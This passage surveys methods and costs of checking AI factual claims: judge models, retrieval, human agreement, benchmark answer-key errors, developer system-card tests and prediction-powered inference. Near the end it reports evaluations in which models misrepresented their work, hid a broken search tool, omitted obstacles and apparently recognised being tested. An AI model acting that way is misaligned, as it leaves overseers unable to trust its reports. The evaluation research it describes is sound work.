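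Some methods try to get more information from a judge that has no reference. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) splits the question "Is this true?" into two separate prompts, one asking the judge whether it can verify the claim and the other whether it can refute it. The program repeats each prompt, takes the majority answer to each, and combines the two results.

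| Can verify? | Can refute? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

The idea comes from bilateralism, the philosophical view that understanding a claim requires knowing when to deny it as well as when to assert it. The paper's example is the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The judge couldn't verify it, because people had reached the Americas earlier, and couldn't refute it, because it is accurate as a statement about European exploration. "Neither" is a useful verdict here because it shows that the claim needs a more precise condition, as "the largest telescope in space" did.

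In a 2026 extended version of the paper, Allen and colleagues tested six models on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of separate F1 scores for true and false answers. Asking two questions raised macro-F1 by 0.062 on average. For the larger models on SimpleQA, it rose from 0.657 to 0.736.

The judges reached a definite verdict on only about 54% of the pairs, since "both" and "neither" count as declining to decide. The method also used about twice as many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) and took nearly three times as long. Some of the improvement may come from skipping hard cases, because the ordinary judge was scored on every pair. A fairer comparison would score the ordinary judge only on the half of the pairs where its confidence is highest.

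The verdicts also depended heavily on the judge. On SimpleQA, GPT models returned "both" 59% of the time and almost never "neither", while Claude models returned "both" 20% of the time and "neither" 30%. A verdict of "both" may therefore reflect the judge more than the claim. Like any internal check, the method misses a falsehood that the judge consistently treats as true, because the judge will verify it and fail to refute it.

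### Comparing true and false framings

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, avoid asking the model for a verdict at all. They measure how probable the model finds the text of a claim after an introduction that describes a factual statement (q₁), and again after one that describes a non-factual statement (q₀). The difference between the logarithms is the evidence, E, which they then convert into a probability:

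$$E = \log q_1 - \log q_0 \qquad P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(E + \alpha)}}$$

α represents how common true claims are to begin with, and is 0 if half are true. Subtracting removes influences that have nothing to do with truth. A claim with rare words, for example, is improbable after either introduction, so much of this effect cancels out.

Suppose the average log probability per token is −2.0 after the factual introduction and −2.4 after the other introduction. Then E is 0.4 and the claim gets a probability of 60%. If the evaluator knows that 80% of such claims are true, α is 1.39 and the probability rises to 86%.

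The researchers tested this method on 48,680 short statements in eight languages, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. It separated true statements from false ones almost as well as comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answers "True" and "False", with an average AUROC of 0.689 against 0.694. But its probabilities were better calibrated, differing from the share of statements that were true by an average of 0.115, compared with 0.206 for the other method.

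But a method can have a small calibration gap without being very informative. In Hindi and Thai, the gap was only about 0.06, but the AUROC was 0.60 or less and the Brier scores were close to 0.25, which a model would get by answering 50% to everything. The gap also depends on α, the assumed split between true and false statements. When the researchers assumed an even split but as many as 90% of the statements were false, the gap grew to about 0.4. Using the correct share reduced it to as little as 0.04, but an evaluator has to check some claims by another method to know that share.

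### What retrieved pages add, and where they mislead

Retrieval solves the main problem with using a judge alone, because a page can contain information that neither model has learned. A search for Webb's launch date finds NASA's mission page, and the judge only has to compare the date there with the one in the claim. The verdict can still be wrong if the page is wrong or the judge misreads it.

Web pages are often outdated. The Webb telescope's launch was planned for 24 December 2021 until bad weather delayed it by a day, so articles from a few days earlier still give the 24th. Ten such articles all repeat one announcement, so their agreement adds little evidence, just as agreement among repeated samples from one model does. An evaluator should therefore check each page's date and where its information came from, and count pages that share an origin as one source.

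Sometimes the pages don't mention the claim at all. This is evidence against the claim only to the extent that the pages would have mentioned it if it were true. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the pages would never include it if it were false. If they would include it 60% of the time when it is true, finding nothing lowers the chance that it is true to 29%, since 0.4/(0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.29. If the claim is about an obscure subcontractor, and the pages would include it only 1% of the time when it is true, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 49.7%.

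Judges don't always make this distinction. *LLMpedia* (2026) used a judge to sort claims into supported, refuted and insufficient evidence, then had a human expert review a sample with 33 verdicts of each kind. For the claims checked against Wikipedia, the expert counted only 24 as refuted. People and the judge agreed least on this category, often because they differed over whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

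"Supported" is also open to interpretation. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported. The researchers think the model was stricter about claims that slightly overstated their source. Judges can also be too lenient. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a finding that citation judges accept claims that the cited passages don't justify. In the paper's own test, judges look for outdated documents by comparing them with an incomplete record. The test scores both the verdict and the judge's reason, because a judge can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason.

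Irrelevant documents make a judge somewhat less accurate, and wrong documents do more harm. When Kumar and colleagues hid the right source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors their judge missed rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. When they replaced the source with a plausible but wrong document, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Requiring it to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

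### How well judges agree with people

The percentage of cases in which people agree with a judge can be misleading, though developers often cite it in the judge's defense. If 95 of 100 claims are true, a judge that calls everything true agrees with a perfect grader 95% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers and concluded that raw agreement systematically overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

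In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three annotators endorsed 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of a judge's verdicts. But the third annotator's agreement with the other two was close to the level expected by chance, because the first two had approved almost everything. The researchers treat the exercise as only a limited check.

These annotators also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a researcher's post, warns that people in this position tend to approve whatever they see, and cites a 2024 experiment in which participants usually did so even when the system was wrong. Graders should therefore reach their own verdicts before seeing the judge's.

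Other studies report both how well people agree with one another and how well they agree with the judge. *DocScope* (2026) tests answers about long documents, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts check its judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The table also includes the legal test described earlier, with its judge's kappa calculated from the published figures.

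| Study | What the graders decided | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DocScope* | Whether statements fit a document | κ = 0.77 to 0.88 | α = 0.61 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | A validity score | κ = 0.82 | κ = 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Whether a legal answer is correct | 88% (κ = 0.74) | κ = 0.88 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Which report is better | 68% | 58% |

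The α in the first row is Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. In that row, the judges seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. But the researchers compared the judges with a combined human standard, and combining verdicts removes some individual mistakes, so the result doesn't mean the judges are better than an expert.

Human disagreement also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose that one report in each pair is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability r. Two experts then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which equals 0.58 when r is 0.7. A perfect judge would match an individual expert only 70% of the time, so the judge's 68% is about as high as anyone could expect. But with only ten pairs of reports, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

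Sometimes experts disagree because they apply different standards. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 accepted the direction of the conclusion but considered one missing section of the law decisive. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the same essay between 5.5 and 6. They also noted the missing section but treated it as a smaller fault. The models' close agreement doesn't show that their mark is correct, because they and the examiners disagreed about how many points to deduct for the omission.

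Clear questions and strict instructions reduce such disagreement but don't eliminate it. Krumdick and colleagues' graders had reference answers and were told to mark a response wrong if any part was wrong, yet all three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses. The researchers left out the 14% without a clear consensus, so the kappas for GPT-4o and the other judges cover only responses on which the graders mostly agreed.

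## What specifying truth conditions costs

Graders agree more often when someone has written a precise question, found a source for its answer and asked a second person to check both. This work takes paid hours, and the spending continues after the benchmark is released. Someone has to update the answer key as facts change, and write new questions if the published ones end up in models' training data. Designers limit these costs mainly by choosing claims that are cheap to judge, so the cheapest benchmarks leave out most of the ten kinds of claim described earlier.

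### Questions with one short answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a good example. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe the rules they gave the annotators who wrote its 4,326 questions:

- The question must have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. The annotator has to ask "which city" or "which company" instead.
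- The answer must never change. A question about a character's partner in a television series has to name the season.
- A web page must support the answer, and a second annotator who hasn't seen the answer must reach the same one. Between them, the two annotators must use at least two different websites.
- At least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models must be wrong, so that the question isn't too easy.

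Of the six telescope claims, only the launch date fits these rules easily. An annotator could ask how wide Webb's mirror is in metres, but not which telescope is the largest in space, because a future launch could change the answer. No question that follows the rules could test the 2040 forecast, the opinion about NASA's investments or the model's report of what it looked up. Wei and colleagues say they don't know whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones.

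Even under these rules, some of the answers were wrong. Wei and colleagues asked a third annotator to answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the replies wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the grader was mistaken in 15, the annotator had answered incompletely in 7, and the annotator had contradicted their own source in 6. The other 28 revealed problems with the questions. For instance, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. From these 28 cases, the researchers estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

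The true rate could be higher, because this check finds only questions that the annotators disagree on. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and three annotators who read the same mistaken article would all give the same wrong answer.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed the other 3,326 for these reasons:

| Reason | Questions removed |
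|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 |
| The source's publisher restricts use by AI developers | 809 |
| Too many questions on one topic or with one type of answer | 637 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| Ambiguous, or the sources conflict | 145 |
| Too easy for the leading models | 73 |

The original annotators had saved themselves effort by repeating a pattern. For example, 119 questions asked when different Colombian municipalities were founded.

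Only 145 of the removals concerned truth conditions, but they came from the 1,218 questions left at that stage, so about 12% of those had a problem, four times the original estimate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Haas and colleagues counted any question whose sources disagreed, even if the answer key was right. They had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which are more likely to have a wrong answer key.

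They also gave many numerical answers a tolerance. Counts of up to 50 had to match exactly, medium-sized quantities could be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model's knowledge had not changed. A tolerance can also be too wide. For a question about "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, an answer that is off by more than 100,000 still counts as correct.

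Models that can search the web get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, so the benchmark is useful only for measuring factual recall without search. Such recall is a narrow part of truthfulness for the many people who now use chatbots that can search.

### Questions that need experts

An annotator with a search engine can't easily check the answer to a graduate-level chemistry question. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by 61 contractors who had doctorates or were working towards them. Two other experts answered each question. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it with web access, spending an average of more than half an hour each. The contractors earned an estimated $95 an hour, and at that rate the three non-experts alone would cost over $140 per question.

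Only the two experts help establish whether the key is right. The non-experts show that the answer is hard to look up, so a large part of the budget goes to establishing difficulty rather than checking the key. The experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts later recognised. The remaining disagreements don't all mean that the key is wrong, since experts can also get a hard question wrong.

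Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, used a competition to get expert questions more cheaply. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to its 2,500 questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 per question. They also saved money on checking by not requiring reviewers to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

Later audits found many errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The exam's organisers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

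Other physics questions had more than one defensible answer. One asks how long a part will last under repeated stress, and the answer depends on the maximum number of cycles the solver assumes. The answer key assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets marked wrong. The physics in the key is fine, but the question lacks part of its truth condition, which the writer could have supplied by stating the number of cycles.

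The way the organisers chose questions probably raised the error rate. They sent a question for review only if leading models failed it, which happened in about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong answer key. Nearly all of these would be sent for review, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. They would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent for review, roughly five times their share of the original attempts. Reviewers who spend five minutes on a question will catch some of these errors, but probably not most.

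Wrong answer keys distort measurements of calibration as well as accuracy, and *HLE-Verified* measures both effects. If a model is 95% sure of a correct answer but the key is wrong, the evaluation records a confident mistake, so the model looks overconfident. *HLE-Verified* revises the faulty questions that could be repaired and keeps those still in dispute as a separate set.

MMLU, an older benchmark, had many errors even though it didn't select for difficulty in this way. Students collected its roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions from freely available sources, at very little cost. In 2024 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of them and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Reporting only the overall score hides the high error rate in virology, and a hospital that looked only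 at the virology score would learn very little about the model.

### Rubrics for long answers

Experts can use a rubric to set conditions for an open-ended answer, but each question takes much more work. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. ResearchRubrics, which Scale AI published in 2025, has about 2,500 criteria for research reports and took more than 2,800 hours of human work, roughly an hour per criterion.

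PaperBench asks a model to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. OpenAI developed the benchmark's 8,316 grading criteria with the papers' authors, and the rubric for a single paper took an expert several days. Grading one attempt would take an expert tens of hours, so the designers could use such detailed criteria only by replacing human graders with a judge model, which costs about $66 per paper.

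Rubrics save effort because the expert decides in advance what to look for, but this means nobody checks the rest of the answer. Suppose a rubric on the Webb telescope awards five points for the right launch date and deducts five for a wrong one. Webb runs on solar power, but an answer that gives the right date and says a nuclear reactor powers the telescope would still get full marks unless the rubric also had a criterion about the power source. Splitting the answer into claims and checking each one would catch this error, but it wouldn't catch a failure to mention the launch date.

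Long answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench for clinicians, each 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers an answer's score by 1.47 points. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

Rubrics also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench, which is more than a year old, is close to a "noise ceiling" for leading models, where further gains mostly reflect noise in the scoring. Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0, a gap of 1.3 points, compared with 4.2 on the Professional version. If models are near the ceiling at such low scores, many of the missing points may come from criteria that a good answer needn't meet, or from a judge that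 misapplies them. So physicians had to write a second benchmark about a year after the first. Benchmarks also have to be run carefully. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the tests.

### Keeping the answers current and secret

SimpleQA avoids having to update its answer key by excluding questions whose answers change. Its annotators could use only questions that someone could have answered by the end of 2023. *The FACTS Leaderboard* has a similar rule for its questions about remembered facts, but allows questions that include a date, such as who the US president was in 1995. It requires Wikipedia to support every answer to these questions. These rules let an answer key last for years, but they exclude questions where outdated knowledge does harm, such as who holds an office now.

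Forecasting sets instead use questions about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, regularly produces 1,000 such questions, many of them by filling in templates from public data series. When a statistics office publishes the relevant figure, the program can settle the question without paying an expert, and no model can have seen the answer in training. The saving again comes from narrowing the subject. A program can write and settle a question about next month's unemployment rate, but not one about whether a court ruling will weaken press freedom. And by the time a one-year question resolves, the developer may have replaced the model.

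Professional exams are another source of fresh questions, and the exam board has already paid people to write and mark them. *JFinBench* (2026) uses the latest Japanese finance certification exams, so its maintainers can update it as new exams appear. Converting the exams into benchmark questions still takes work. Early versions of the software treated a numbered list of conditions inside a question as the answer options, and copied "continued on the next page" into the question text, so the researchers kept a person at the final step. Exam questions also need definite answers so that they can be marked, which gives this approach the same bias towards settled facts as SimpleQA.

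Secrecy helps keep test questions out of training data but makes the answer key harder to check. GPQA's creators ask people not to post its questions online, and Humanity's Last Exam has a separate private set. Outsiders found errors in the exam's public questions by reading them, but they can't read the private ones.

Known errors in a benchmark's answer key are at least useful for detecting contamination. If about 3% of the key is wrong, a model that always tells the truth should score about 97%. A model that scores 99.5% has probably learned some of the key, and an evaluator can test this by checking whether its answers match the known errors.

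The table summarises the costs and errors that researchers have reported for these benchmarks. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Benchmark | Size | Who supplied the conditions | Reported time or money | Reported problems with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 questions | Two annotators per question | – | About 3% |
| MMLU | About 16,000 questions | Students, from existing sources | – | About 6.5% |
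| GPQA | 448 questions | 61 writers and two expert checkers per question | About $95 an hour | Experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | Nearly 1,000 contributors | $500,000 in prizes | 16 of 99 in physics; 18% to 30% in chemistry and biology |
| HealthBench | 48,562 criteria | 262 physicians | – | – |
| PaperBench | 8,316 criteria | OpenAI, with the papers' authors | Several days per rubric | – |
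| ResearchRubrics | About 2,500 criteria | Experts | Over 2,800 hours | – |
| ForecastBench | 1,000 questions per round | Mostly a program and public data | Waiting for the events | – |

The rubric benchmarks have no comparable error rate partly because a criterion is harder to prove wrong than a date. Two physicians can disagree about whether a good answer must mention a side effect, and neither can settle the matter by looking it up.

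### What developers report about their models

Developers test their own models and choose which results to publish. Their reports from 2026 cover few kinds of claim. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes three tests of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, without web access. Anthropic used SimpleQA Verified, an outside benchmark called AA-Omniscience, and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Anthropic's main measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the net score is about 33.

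OpenAI reported SimpleQA and PersonQA results in 2025, but the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra system card has only one test, which uses conversations that ChatGPT users flagged as containing a factual error. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error in these conversations and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and shows the rates in a chart. OpenAI's late-October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also lists only this test under hallucinations.

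Using real conversations is a sensible way to test more than short questions, and users flag errors without being paid. But they can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks when Webb launched because they don't know will not object if the model wrongly answers 24 December. The test therefore misses many of the most harmful falsehoods, because users don't recognise them.

The choice of conversations may also favour new models. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. If an evaluator collects the conversations in which the first model failed and tests both models on them, the first will look much worse, although the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, but the way the conversations were chosen also affects the comparison between models. The size of the effect depends on which earlier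 models produced the flagged conversations.

The test is also hard for outsiders to assess. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, a reader can't work out how much of a difference between two models might be due to chance.

Separate tests do cover a model's claims about its own work. OpenAI gave Astra coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claiming to have verified something it hadn't. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, where the search tool didn't work, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

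These tests take fairly little work because the evaluator builds the situation and so already knows what happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that on a related measure, the two later GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. He adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

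None of these factuality tests gives a separate score for predictions, stated probabilities, claims about causes or disputed questions. A flagged conversation could contain any of them, but a single error rate doesn't show which. A buyer who wants a model to summarise contracts or assess the effects of a minimum wage would learn little from the published figures about the claims they care about most.

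### Cheaper ways to check

Automatic checking costs far less than human checking. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues put the cost of checking one long answer at $4 with people and $0.19 with SAFE, their search-based checker.

The researchers compared SAFE's verdicts with existing human verdicts on about 16,000 facts and found that they agreed on 72%. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. This is encouraging, but the human annotators had worked from Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the whole web. Some of the annotators' apparent errors may have been correct reports that Wikipedia didn't support a fact. The comparison also doesn't show how often SAFE and the annotators were both wrong about the same fact.

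Many labour-saving methods share this last weakness, because they send people only the disputed items. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a simple version for statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions. The researchers reread a question only if at most one model had chosen the keyed answer. They found two wrong keys, both in the same high-school exam. This took little time and caught errors that would have penalised every good model.

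But such a check misses questions where the key is wrong and most models make the same mistake, so corrections tend to raise scores. An evaluator can estimate how many of these errors she has missed by also checking a random sample of the undisputed items, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for consistent answers.

Sampling can also replace a full audit of a benchmark. *MisleadQA* (2026) checked 150 items, a fixed number from each part of the benchmark. Six annotators worked in pairs, and both members of the pair approved 149 of the items. With a simple random sample of that size, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to nearly 4%.

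The more important limit is that the annotators assumed the source facts were correct and checked only whether each text supported its intended answer. The 99% pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the answers are true.

Evaluators can also save time by having a model draft a rubric for an expert to correct. Drafting takes seconds, and deleting a bad criterion is quicker than writing a good one. But an expert correcting a draft can easily overlook criteria that it omits. To estimate how many are missing, evaluators can have experts write their own rubrics for a few randomly chosen questions without seeing the drafts. If the experts list 50 essential criteria and the drafts contain 40 of them, the drafts are missing about 20%. Evaluators can then decide whether the time saved justifies the omissions.

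### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

To estimate what share of 10,000 claims are true, an evaluator can use prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method combines many easily obtained verdicts with a few that take more work.

1. A judge model checks all 10,000 claims and passes 90%.
2. Experts check 200 of them, chosen at random, and pass 84%.
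3. The judge passed 91% of the same 200 claims, so on this sample it was 7 points too generous.
4. The evaluator subtracts this from the overall figure: 90% − 7% = 83%.

In general, if J is the judge's pass rate and E is the experts':

$$\text{estimate} = J_{\text{all}} - (J_{\text{sample}} - E_{\text{sample}})$$

The experts' own figure, 84%, would also be a fair estimate. The judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise, and that depends on how often it disagrees with the experts about individual claims. Suppose they differ on 22 of the 200. The judge must have passed 18 claims that the experts failed and failed 4 that they passed, since 18 − 4 = 14, which is 7% of 200. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the truth because of chance in the sampling, is then:

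$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.11 - 0.07^2}{200}} \approx 0.023$$

The first term comes from the judge's 10,000 verdicts and is tiny. The second comes from the 200 comparisons, where 0.11 is the share of disagreements and 0.07 is the average difference. The result is 2.3 percentage points. With the experts' 200 verdicts alone, it would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{200}} \approx 0.026$$

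The judge's 10,000 extra verdicts reduce the standard error only from 2.6 points to 2.3. The evaluator could get the same precision by having experts check about 50 more claims. If each expert verdict costs $10, the judge saves her about $500 and is worth running only if its verdicts cost less than 5 cents each.

A judge saves more when it disagrees with the experts less often, and it does harm when it disagrees too often. In the next table, only the number of disagreements changes. The judge always passes 91% of the sample, and the experts always pass 84%.

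| Disagreements in the sample of 200 | Standard error | Expert checks needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14, all cases where the judge is too generous | 1.8 points | About 400 |
| 22 | 2.3 points | About 250 |
| 40 | 3.1 points | About 140 |

The judge is equally biased in all three rows, and the correction removes that bias. Disagreement that the evaluator can't predict, however, adds to the standard error. In the last row, she would do better to ignore the judge and use the experts' 84%.

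She can avoid that outcome by giving the judge less weight. Later versions of the method multiply the judge's contribution by a number, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to make the standard error as small as possible. In the example with 22 disagreements, the best weight is about two thirds, which gives an estimate of 83.3% and a standard error of 2.2 points. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, the share of expert checks that the judge can save is:

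$$\text{saving} = \rho^2$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. It is about 0.53 in the example, so even unlimited judging could reduce the number of expert checks needed by only 28%. Halving the number would require a correlation of 0.71.

By the same arithmetic, precise comparisons between models require many expert checks. With a standard error of 2.3 points, the true share could plausibly lie between 78.5% and 87.5%. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many checks, or 800 instead of 200. The calculation also assumes that the sampled claims are independent. If the 200 claims came from only ten answers, many of the errors might have a common cause, such as one confused paragraph, and the estimate would be less precise than calculated.

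The experts have to check a sample of the same claims that the judge checked. An evaluator who measures the judge's bias on launch dates can't use the result to correct its verdicts on medical advice. The method also assumes the experts are right. If they mark a false claim as true because a standard textbook repeats it, the correction moves the estimate toward what it would be if the textbook were right, with a smaller standard error than before.
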